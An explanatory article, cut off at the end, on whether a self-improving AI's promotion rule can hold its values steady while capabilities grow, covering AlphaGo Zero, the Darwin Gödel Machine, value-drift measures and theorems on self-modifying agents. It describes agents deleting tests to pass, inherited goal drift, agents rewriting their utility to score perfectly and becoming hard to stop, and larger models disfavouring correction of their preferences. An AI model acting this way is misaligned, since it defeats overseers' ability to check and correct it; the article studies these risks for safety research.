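# Whether a self-improving AI's promotion objective can keep its values steadier than its capabilities

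## How a self-improving system promotes a new version

A self-improving AI system makes changed versions of itself and keeps some of them. The idea dates to at least 1966, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about machines able to design more capable successors. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a learning system that generates modified descendants of itself and evaluates them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) sorts today's systems by what they change. Some update the weights of the underlying model, which are the numbers learned in training. Others change only the scaffold around the model, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffold changes are usually faster to make and easier to undo than weight changes.

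The loop has the same steps in both cases. The system, or a process that runs it, proposes a change. A test scores the changed version. A rule then determines whether this version replaces the current one, becomes the parent of further versions, or is discarded.

A candidate is a changed version of the system that has not yet been accepted or rejected. The promotion objective is the rule for deciding which candidates to accept. Every later version descends from accepted candidates, so traits that the rule rewards can build up over many rounds. Other traits can change without anyone choosing the change.

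### Capabilities, values and value functions

Capabilities are how well a system does tasks, whatever the tasks are for. Values are the stable dispositions that determine what a system chooses when it could do several things. Suppose two coding agents can both repair a faulty program, but a test stands in the way. One deletes the test and the other reports it. The agents may be equally capable even though they have different values. Observing values requires tests that played no part in promotion, because selecting systems on a test can produce ones that do well only on that test.

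A value function is a fixed function that scores outcomes by the values the system is meant to have. Designers can rarely compute one for anything that matters, so they put a proxy preference into the objective, which is a measurable stand-in for the preference they mean. A typical example is using a benchmark score in place of "is a good programmer".

Early designs differed widely in who or what applied the rule. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving heuristics, relied on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive heuristics by hand. Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, promoted changes provisionally and undid any that did not lead to a lasting increase in the rate of reward. His Gödel machine of 2003 had the strictest rule, since it would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raised expected utility.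 Its promotion objective and value function are nearly the same. Nobody has made the design practical, because such proofs are infeasible for almost any change worth making. Later systems use experiments instead.

### AlphaGo Zero: win a match

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero has about the simplest experimental rule there is. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published in *Nature* in October 2017, trained a single neural network from random weights by self-play, which is training in which a system learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Three processes ran side by side:

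1. The best player so far played against itself, 25,000 games per iteration, and chose each move with a search of 1,600 simulations.
2. An optimiser trained the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps it put out a checkpoint, and that checkpoint was the candidate.
3. An evaluator played 400 games between the candidate and the best player. A candidate that won more than 55% took over as best player, produced the training games from then on, and became the opponent for the next candidate.

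Silver and colleagues set the margin at 55% to avoid "selecting on noise alone", and it prevents most promotions by chance. If the games are independent, a candidate exactly as strong as the incumbent wins an average of 200 out of 400, with a standard deviation of ten, so it reaches the 221 wins needed for promotion about one time in fifty. The three-day training run had 700,000 steps and therefore about 700 candidates, so a few could have been promoted by luck.

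AlphaGo Zero is also a good place to separate a value function from something with a confusingly similar name. For each board position the network outputs move probabilities p and a number v, its forecast of who will win. Reinforcement-learning researchers often call v a value function, but "learned value estimate" is the safer term. When the game ends, the rules of Go give the actual result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then minimises

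l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the forecast v towards the result z. The second pulls the move probabilities p towards π, the probabilities found by the search, and the third keeps the weights θ small. The scoring behind z stays the same throughout training, so z serves as the value function. The estimate v changes with every checkpoint and can be wrong. The evaluator counts wins, so a candidate with confident forecasts but a poor record is not promoted.

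Two months later, DeepMind dropped the evaluation match. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, which continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest weights. AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40, but the two programs differed in other ways too, so the score is weak evidence of whether the evaluation match was useful. Without an evaluator, every update is a promotion, so the training loss is the only promotion objective left, even if nobody wrote it down as one.

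### The Darwin Gödel Machine: keep an archive

In Go there is one current player and one challenger. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the idea of a single current version. Their system evolves coding agents. Each agent is a Python program built around a language model whose weights stay frozen, and the first one had just two tools, for running shell commands and for viewing and overwriting files. One round goes like this:

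1. The algorithm draws parents from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent attempted and writes up one general improvement as if it were a bug report.
3. The parent implements that improvement in its own code. The result is the candidate.
4. The candidate attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code it gets 50 more, and on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, the strongest go on to 200 tasks in all.
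5. Any candidate that runs and can still edit a codebase joins the archive, whatever its score.

Step 5 is a gate, a pass-or-fail condition, and a low one. Even so, only about half of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run (51.3%) kept the basic ability to edit code. Most of the selecting happens back in step 1. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n children with working code-editing gets the weight

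w = s × h, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) and h = 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The first factor favours high scores, the second favours agents that have few working children. Take an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and one that solves 20%, both without children. Their weights are 0.5 and about 0.047, so the algorithm picks the stronger one roughly ten times as often. Once the stronger agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost level.

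The archive improved the system's performance. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, and the final best agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. A version that always branched from the top scorer reached 39.7%, and one that kept only the latest working agent reached 23.0%. But the archive can also preserve changes in values. If a candidate picks up an odd disposition that doesn't lower its benchmark score, nothing in the rule removes the disposition, and a high score will give the candidate more descendants.

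### A model that accepts or rejects its own edit

In both systems described so far, a procedure outside the candidate makes the final decision on promotion. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), the model itself makes that decision. The model is Qwen3.5 27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, and its task is to get better at competition mathematics by changing its own weights directly, without any training.

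A session starts with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. Most of the failures are unfinished answers. In one session, 80.5% of the answers hit the length limit, while 96% of the finished answers were correct. The model then writes code that changes its weight matrices. It can run code up to 200 times and make up to 20 requests to run the network. It can also request a paired test, in which the edited and unedited networks answer the same problems with the same random seeds. The copy of the model that does the reasoning keeps its original weights throughout.

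The first version of the experiment left submission entirely to the model. The second, which produced the main results, added a check. Fan and colleagues held back 300 practice problems that the session could not read or use. Once the model settles on an edit, the framework compares the edited network with the unedited one, once, on 256 of these problems, with two answers per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per answer. The model sees the result and replies SUBMIT or WITHDRAW. Its written instructions are to submit an edit only if it clearly reduces the number of answers lost to the failure it was meant to repair and does not significantly lower accuracy, and to submit nothing if no edit meets both conditions.

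Eight such sessions took place. In three the model rejected every edit it had tried, so there was nothing to check. In two the check showed a gain of 0.2 percentage points and the model withdrew. The other three edits went through:

| Session | Gain on the check (standard error) | Gain on 490 new problems (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.5 (1.2) | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |
| 2 | +6.6 (1.5) | +4.0 (2.3 to 5.7) |
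| 8 | +2.5 (1.2) | +6.6 (5.0 to 8.1) |

The check is a rough guide, then. The same reading of +2.5 preceded the smallest real gain and the largest. (The new problems also allowed longer answers, up to 16,384 tokens, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing.)

Each submitted edit replaces the model in use, but every session starts from the original weights, and the check compares the edit with those weights rather than with the version it would replace. Session 8's edit replaced session 2's despite scoring lower on the check. It was more accurate on the new problems, at 63.8% against 61.3%, so the accuracy of the model in use rose with every submission, but the rule did not guarantee this. AlphaGo Zero guards against replacing a better version with a worse one by playing each new version against the incumbent, though noise can still let a worse one through.

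### Which parts of the loop the system can edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites much of itself, but it cannot change step 2 of its loop, which is hand-written and turns test results into an instruction. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this design assumes a better score on coding tasks means a better self-improver, which is true only because rewriting yourself is also a coding task. If the benchmark were poetry, a system that scored higher would not necessarily be better at changing its own code. In the terms used here, the coding score is a proxy preference for the ability to self-improve, and a decent one only in coding.

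A hyperagent removes the assumption by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the modifications, in one editable program. The meta agent can rewrite itself. It receives the earlier evaluation results and the number of rounds remaining, so it has a fair amount of information about how its successors will perform. In experiments on coding, paper review, robot reward design and grading mathematical solutions, hyperagents developed new tools for improving themselves, such as persistent memory and performance tracking, and some of these tools still helped when transferred to another domain.

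| System | What the system can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The network's weights | Rules of Go, search algorithm, training loss, the 400-game match |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including prompts, tools and workflow | Language model, the step that writes instructions, archive, choice of parents, benchmark |
| Hyperagents (main experiments) | The agent's code and the procedure that writes modifications | Language models, evaluation, choice of parents |
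| Self-rewriting model | Most of its weights, and the final decision to submit | Input embedding, last normalisation, output layer, the reserved problems and their grading |

In all four, the system cannot change the test that produces the score. The researchers chose this restriction, and they may not always keep it. Zhang and colleagues write in *Hyperagents* that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify its parent selection and evaluation too, and they report preliminary results with an editable selection step. If the system can edit that step, a designer who has written a careful condition into the promotion objective also has to make sure the condition stays there.

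Several of the *Hyperagents* researchers work at Meta's FAIR and Superintelligence labs, so this work has reached the large AI companies. Their system changes the software around closed models whose weights stay frozen, and they say that it does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Ren and colleagues describe self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes to deployed systems.

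### What the scores leave out

None of these promotion objectives contains a separate term for values. AlphaGo Zero's evaluator counts wins. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents use an agent's task performance and its number of working children. The self-rewriting study measures accuracy and unfinished answers.

For Go the omission is harmless, because people only want the player to win and the evaluator measures that directly. The other systems run on language models that could do many things besides the benchmark, so the score covers only part of what people want from them. Zhang and colleagues warn in the 2025 paper that if benchmarks fail to capture properties such as safety and robustness, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations". They ran their agents in isolated environments, monitored the code changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour, but this monitoring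 was not part of the promotion rule. They also suggest adding safety properties to the evaluation criteria, or keeping an unmodifiable part of the system that can halt the rest. Fan and colleagues want every new version that a model makes of itself to be evaluated for safety as well as for the task, and confirmed by a person before use, but their own acceptance step includes neither the safety evaluation nor the human confirmation.

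### The question

Let A₀ be the original system and Aₙ the version after n promotions. Can a designer write the promotion objective so that Aₙ is far more capable than A₀ but its values have changed much less, as measured by tests the objective does not use?

The rule must require more capability, since a rule that rejects every candidate keeps values perfectly steady without improving capability. The comparison with A₀ matters because a rule that compares each candidate only with its predecessor can pass a hundred small changes that add up to a large one. The designer may decide to change some values, so the concern is value drift, meaning change across versions that nobody decided on. "Much less" is not yet defined, because a gain in accuracy and a shift in what a system chooses have different units.

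## Measuring changes in values against changes in capabilities

Raw score changes on two tests can't show whether an AI's values changed more than its capabilities, because the size of each change depends on the test's scale. Suppose a candidate scores 6 points higher than the current version on a coding benchmark and 3 points lower on a test of honesty. Its values seem to have changed half as much as its capabilities. But if the coding benchmark were marked out of 10 instead of 100, the gain would be 0.6 points, and its values would seem to have changed five times as much.

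### A common scale

One way to get both changes onto the same scale is to divide each by a reference gap, meaning the difference in score between two systems that are clearly far apart. For capability, this could be the gap between two successive generations of models. For honesty, it could be the gap between the original system and a copy that the designer has deliberately mistrained to lie. Then

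c = gain in capability score / capability gap

v = loss in value score / value gap

ratio = v / c

Suppose the newer generation scores 20 points above the older one on capabilities. A candidate that gains 6 points has then moved by 0.30 of that gap. Suppose also that the original system answers honestly 94% of the time and the mistrained copy 64%, a gap of 30 points. If the candidate's honesty falls from 94% to 91%, it has moved by 0.10 of that gap. The ratio of the change in values to the change in capabilities is one third. "Values change less than capabilities" means this ratio is below 1, so the candidate passes.

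The result depends on the size of the gaps. Mistraining the copy further, to 34% honesty, would double the value gap and halve the measured loss. The designer has to set both gaps before the first candidate arrives, because choosing them afterwards could let almost any candidate pass.

The honesty test can also mislead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, found that many honesty tests actually measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct. On their own benchmark, which separates the two, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. If the honesty test actually measured accuracy, its score would rise with capability, and the ratio would look excellent even if the system had started to lie more.

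Scores on tests of values are also noisy. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) borrows two checks from psychometrics. Test-retest reliability is how consistent a model's choices are when it gets the same prompt again, and parallel-forms reliability is how consistent they are when the prompt changes in details that should not matter. If rewording the questions moves the honesty score by 4 points, a 3-point drop is weak evidence of a real change, no matter how many questions the test has.

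### Why the ratio needs a limit beside it

Now let the same small change happen ten times.

| Promotions | Capability gain, in gaps | Honesty | Honesty lost, in gaps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 91% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 79% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 64% | 1.00 | 0.33 |

After ten rounds the system is as dishonest as the copy that the designer trained to lie, yet the ratio has not changed. Every round would also have passed under a stricter maximum ratio of one half. A candidate can also offset a loss of honesty with a gain in capability. One that gains 20 points of capability in a single round can lose 29 points of honesty and still pass, because a loss of 0.97 of a gap is less than a gain of 1.

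So the ratio also needs an absolute limit on the total loss since the original version. Medical researchers have met the same problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than the standard one. *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes how a slightly worse drug can pass and become the standard for the next generation of trials, which can reduce effectiveness over time.

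Regulators base their margins on something close to a reference gap. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, American and European guidelines typically aim to preserve at least 50% of the standard drug's effect. A second margin reflects the smallest difference that would matter to patients, and the narrower of the two applies. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials.

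In the honesty example, preserving half of the gap means losing at most 15 points, so honesty may not fall below 79%. It reaches 79% after five promotions, and the sixth candidate fails. If the people who rely on the system would accept a loss of only 5 points, that stricter limit applies and the second candidate fails.

Should the limit tighten as the system becomes more capable? There is a good case for it. The harm from a bad disposition depends on how often it shows and on what the system can do when it does. A model that lies in 9% of its answers is a nuisance as a homework helper and a serious danger as an agent that runs a company's accounts. If harm grows in proportion to capability, holding the expected harm steady means shrinking the permitted loss in the same proportion. A simple version would be

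limit = 0.5 / (1 + C)

where C is the total capability gain in gaps. After two rounds of the example the limit is 0.31 and the loss is 0.20, which passes. After three, the limit is 0.26 and the loss is 0.30, which fails. The loop stops with honesty at 88% instead of 79%, but it has gained only 12 points of capability instead of 30.

A limit like this eventually falls below the noise in the test. With noise of 4 points, that happens once capability has risen by 2.75 gaps, and from then on the designer needs a better test to tell a pass from a fail. The exact formula is arbitrary, and harm may grow faster or slower than capability. But keeping the limit constant while the system gains access to more also relies on an assumption about harm, and probably a worse one.

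Even a limit on the total loss covers only losses the test can detect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows this formally for programs that attempt a fixed set of tasks. The benchmark counts the tasks a program solves before a timeout, and the true score counts those it would solve with unlimited time. Each new version can raise the benchmark score while the true score falls. For example, each version might learn to solve one new task quickly but lose the ability to solve two that take longer than the timeout. This can happen without deception, and a guarantee for one step does not extend to a series of steps. The suggested remedy is to use a quick test in each round and occasionally re-evaluate with a larger budget. For honesty, that could mean a long audit after every few promotions. It is an open question how fast drift could grow if the process that proposes changes adapted to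 the audit schedule.

### SAHOO: a drift index with a threshold

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, March 2026) describes a framework with most of these parts: a comparison with the original version, an absolute limit and a ratio. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues ran it on Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, with 189 tasks. These were 63 programming problems from HumanEval, 63 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 63 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The model answered each task, received feedback and answered again, for up to 20 cycles.

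In every cycle the framework compares the new answer with the first one and computes a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical

The semantic part is the distance between the two answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The distributional part measures how far recent answers as a group have moved from the baseline group. The structural part covers length, number of lines, code blocks and lists, and the lexical part compares word frequencies. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of which answers had drifted, and set the threshold at 0.44.

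A run should stop when the index passes the threshold, when the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, when an answer satisfies none of its constraints, when quality has barely changed for three cycles, or when the run reaches the maximum number of cycles. The constraints are explicit requirements, such as writing valid Python or not inventing facts.

The framework also reports a Capability Alignment Ratio, which divides the gain in quality by the drift:

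CAR = (Q − Q₀) / GDI

CAR inverts the earlier ratio, so a higher number is better. But it has no reference gaps, so a CAR of 0.67 does not show whether values changed more or less than capabilities.

| | Code | Truthfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, first to last | 0.672 to 0.795 | 0.678 to 0.704 | 0.689 to 0.805 |
| Relative gain | 18.3% | 3.8% | 16.8% |
| Mean GDI | 0.320 | 0.354 | 0.330 |
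| Constraint violations | 0 | 170 | 0 |
| CAR as reported | 0.671 | 0.599 | 0.675 |
| CAR from the mean gain and mean GDI | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

Quality rose in all three areas and average drift stayed below 0.44, but this does not show that the model's values held steady, because the index measures changes in text, which need not be changes in values. When the model replaces a wrong solution with a correct one, the meaning and layout of its answer change and the index goes up. Adding the word "not" to a long answer can reverse its advice while hardly moving the index. An agent that deletes an inconvenient test can write the same closing report as one that repairs the program.

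Of the 170 truthfulness violations, for example, 91 were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence, yet the mean index for truthfulness was only slightly higher than for code and mathematics. The constraint checks detected the invented facts but did not necessarily end the run, because the rule for ending a run applies only when an answer satisfies none of its constraints.

It is also doubtful whether the model changed. Sahoo and colleagues turn the feedback into a new prompt, apply it, and call the result the improved model. They describe no update to the weights, so the experiment tracks successive drafts of an answer more than successive versions of a system. They argue that drift would probably have been much higher without safeguards, but they did not run the loop that way to check.

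Some of the figures cannot all be right:

- The reported CAR is far above what the average gains and drift scores imply. Averaging task by task can give a different answer from dividing the averages, but not this different. With the reported means and standard deviations, a CAR of 0.599 for truthfulness would need an average gain of at least 0.19. The reported gain is 0.026.
- The share of tasks that converged is 27.5% in one place, 91.5% in another and 91.0% in the main results. The accompanying count, 173 of 189, fits 91.5%.
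- Calibration used six tasks according to one passage and 18 according to another.
- The total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 189 times 20. That would mean that no run stopped early, although the stopping rules should have ended most of them at around cycle eight.

So the numbers are poor evidence that drift stayed under control. The design's comparison with the original version and its separate checks on explicit constraints are still worth keeping. But Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original is already misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point.

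### Choices between outcomes

Choices are better evidence of values than wording. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied the choices of 23 language models among 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models saw two outcomes at a time and had to answer A or B, with the order swapped to cancel any bias towards one position. The researchers then fitted a utility to every outcome, with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that

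P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have the same mean, the model should pick each half the time. If the means differ by twice the square root in the formula, it should pick the one with the higher mean about 98% of the time.

The result is a list of 500 utilities for each model. Mazeika and colleagues compared the lists of different models by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional. A designer could compare Aₙ with A₀ this way and use the mistrained copy to set the reference gap. But a single similarity score can miss a large change in one value. If the utilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only one outcome switches between strongly liked (+2) and strongly disliked (−2), the similarity is still 0.984. A score that high would not warn the designer even if the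 outcome were "the system deceives its operators", so each value that matters needs its own limit.

To test whether such utilities affect what a model does, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, and smaller models did so less often. This supports a stricter limit on preference changes as capability grows, because the same shift in preferences changes more decisions in a system that acts on its preferences more consistently.

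In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that models' preferences predicted their choices but not the quality of their work. They fitted utilities for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which preferences did match models' donation advice and refusals. A shift in utilities may therefore affect what a system recommends without affecting how hard it works.

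Forced A-or-B choices can also distort measurements of a model's values. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares results for the same countries with and without a neutral option, and attributes much of the apparent ranking to the forced choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) covers 24 models that could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. Between 48.2% and 100% of their stated preferences were neutral. A drift test should therefore include a neutral option, since forced choices may not show that a candidate has moved from "it depends" to a firm view.

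A model's measured values also depend on context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but exchange rates between them, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. Comparing two versions in one context is still fair, but the result may be a poor guide to other contexts. A designer would do better to test in several contexts and apply the limit to the worst result.

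### Choices with work attached

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method, in which 20 models chose between tasks and then did the ones they chose. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, as in Mazeika and colleagues' work. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. An ordinary honesty test would miss this because the tester picks the questions. A system could keep answering honestly 94% of the time while getting steadily better at avoiding such questions.

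Researchers can observe agents' behaviour directly. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines drift as a tendency to depart from neutral baseline behaviour when the environment offers competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents tested drifted more over long tasks and under adversarial pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents managed a hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation and mostly kept to their goal under pressure. But when they received a history in which weaker agents had drifted, they often continued the drift.

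That result is a problem for self-improving systems that pass on memory, logs or prompts, because a candidate could pass every test from a clean start and then adopt its predecessor's bad behavior once it is in use. Tests should include the history the candidate will inherit.

### Values traced through post-training

For systems that change their weights, it helps to know when in training their values move. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models during post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the issue. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. Drift time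 is the share of training steps it takes for that probability to come close to its highest or lowest point.

Most of the change in values came during supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. When a Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first 9% of training. The same model became more supportive of immigration when trained instead on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions. Scores on general benchmarks did not fall, so a designer who checked only those benchmarks would have missed the changes in values.

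The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model to favour one answer over another. With standard datasets it had less effect, although one method still raised support on climate change by 0.27. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take much the same position. When they built pairs with opposite positions, DPO, a common method, raised support on immigration by 0.53. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in Gemini, where versions with only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the production models on safety tests. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families.

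Political stances are only part of what a system values, and an opinion in a chat is weaker evidence than a choice with consequences. But testing at intervals also works with other measures. It lets a designer tie a shift to the stage and the data that caused it, which comparing only the first and last versions cannot do.

### When a change is a correction

All these limits presuppose that the original values are the right ones, which is open to dispute. A system's values may conflict, and thinking the conflict through may lead it to give one up, in which case that value was arguably a mistake. New information can also show that a value rested on a false belief. On this view, a system that can never revise its values keeps its designers' errors, and may have to be less general to stay that stable.

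Some apparent changes in values are only the result of learning. A model that learns a drug is dangerous will stop recommending it, even if it cares about patients as much as before. The designer can check for this by stating the relevant facts in the question, so that the old and new versions of the model choose using the same information. If they still choose differently, their values probably differ.

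That leaves genuine changes, and their size does not show whether they are improvements. An objective can still separate authorised changes from drift if the designer declares in advance which value should change, in which direction and by how much. Then

drift = measured score − (original score + authorised change)

Suppose the designer decides that honesty should rise from 94% to 97%. A candidate at 97% has then not drifted, and one at 91% has drifted by 6 points, although a plain measure of distance from the old score would give 3 points for both. Mazeika and colleagues give an example of an authorised change with a definite target. They altered a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, and political bias fell. People who disagree about whether such an assembly should have the authority can still check whether the model matches it.

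Training can fail to produce a declared change in values. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained eleven versions of a Llama model to agree with Democrats or Republicans to different degrees, and then tried to bring them back to the middle. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mix of opinions worked for all eleven. DPO on an even mix changed them little, and an extreme version needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to return to the middle. Some training paths that included GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, could not restore the balance with any mix. Supervised fine-tuning also tends to exaggerate any imbalance in its data, so a correction can overshoot.

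Two models can also get the same score on a value but hold it with different firmness. In the two-stage version of this experiment, some models leaned Republican from the first stage on, while others started neutral and leaned Republican only at the end. An intervention meant to override the preference flipped 2% of answers in the first group and 10% in the second. A designer who corrects a value should therefore test whether the score is right and whether the correction survives pressure.

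Larger models may also be less accepting of correction. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which the models' own preferences had reversed, and larger models tended to give lower ratings to reversals of their strongest preferences. The researchers stress that this is not evidence that current models resist retraining. Still, an objective that always rewards steady values could favour candidates that are hard to correct, so the promotion objective should reward steadiness only where nobody has authorised a change.

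The hardest case is a change in values that the system itself proposes, on the grounds that it has reflected and now knows better. It may be right, but it is safer to treat the change as drift until someone approves it. Rejecting a good revision does less harm than accepting a bad one, because the system can propose the good revision again in the next round, whereas every later version inherits the bad one.

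## Letting the current version's value function judge the next

The simplest judge of a candidate is the version it would replace. That version already has a value function, so it can forecast the future with the candidate in charge, forecast the future without it, and compare the scores:

promote if V_now(future with the candidate) > V_now(future without it)

In theory, this rule lets capabilities improve while keeping values steady, without a separate term for values in the objective. A candidate that pursues the same goals more skilfully passes because it would bring about a better future by the current version's standard, while an equally skilful candidate with different goals fails because it would bring about a worse one.

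The Gödel machine's proofs use its present utility function, so even a change to that function has to satisfy the old one first. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any capable, goal-seeking system will protect its goals, because a future self with other goals would not work towards the present ones. His example is an agent that loves books. If someone altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now wants to keep, so it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration. This tendency is called goal preservation.

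Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gave a short proof that the agent in his model never changes its policy, the rule that turns the history so far into its next choice. At every step, the agent chooses an action and the policy it will use next. It takes the pair with the highest expected utility and keeps its present policy if there is a tie. To replace the present policy, a new one would have to do strictly better in some later situation, but the present policy already picks the best available pair in every situation. The proof also assumes a constant discount rate and an environment that cannot read or alter the agent's program.

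### Three ways to score a self-modification

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that much depends on how the agent does its calculations. At each step in their model, the agent acts on the world and can also choose, without penalty, its next policy or its next utility function. The utility function gives every step a number from 0 to 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less.

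That utility function is a value function in the sense used so far. Everitt and colleagues keep the term "value function" for the expected total of future utility, and they define it in three ways:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ V(h′, present policy)]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, present policy)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, next policy)]

Here h is the history so far, a is the action together with any self-modification, and h′ is the history after the world responds. E averages over the responses the agent thinks possible. V repeats the calculation from h′ onwards. The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the utility function it will have at that step, while the other two use their present one at every step. Only the realistic agent takes into account that a modified agent will act differently.

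Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns 0.5 a step. After the rewrite every move looks perfect to the agent, so it plays carelessly and earns 0.1 by the original function. A steady utility of c per step is worth c / (1 − 0.9), or 10c. Counting from the step after the rewrite:

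| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later moves from | Honest play | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function in force at the time | Present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present utility function | Present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present utility function | The policy the rewrite leaves behind | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself, the ignorant one has no preference, and the realistic one refuses.

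### The theorems

Theorem 14 shows that the chess result holds for hedonistic agents in general. No step can be worth more than 1, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ). A policy that keeps setting the utility function to 1 reaches this maximum from any starting point, so no other policy can beat it. Foreseeing its later behaviour doesn't deter the agent, because it will also be satisfied with that behaviour. In the worst case, the agent will care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it may be hard for people to stop.

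Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant agent is indifferent between two policies that make the same move in the world but different changes to the agent. The world responds only to the move, the utility function ignores self-modifications, and the agent assumes that its present policy will choose all later moves, so every term in the two policies' sums is the same. The agent might therefore leave itself alone or wreck itself.

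Theorem 16 gives a reassuring result. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it ever adopts will act just as well, judged by the original utility function. The proof goes step by step. If the agent has chosen optimally so far, it may now consider a successor that would do worse after some possible response from the world. The agent gives every response a probability above zero, so making the same move and keeping the original policy would have a strictly higher expected score. An optimal agent therefore doesn't choose the flawed successor, and the same argument applies at the next step.

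Hibbard's proof needs the rule about ties. Without that rule, the proof establishes only that some optimal policy leaves itself alone, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues improved on Hibbard's result by proving that all optimal policies of a realistic agent are safe in this sense, however the agent breaks ties. The utility function doesn't have to punish self-modification either, so the agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code.

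### An optimal agent has nothing to improve

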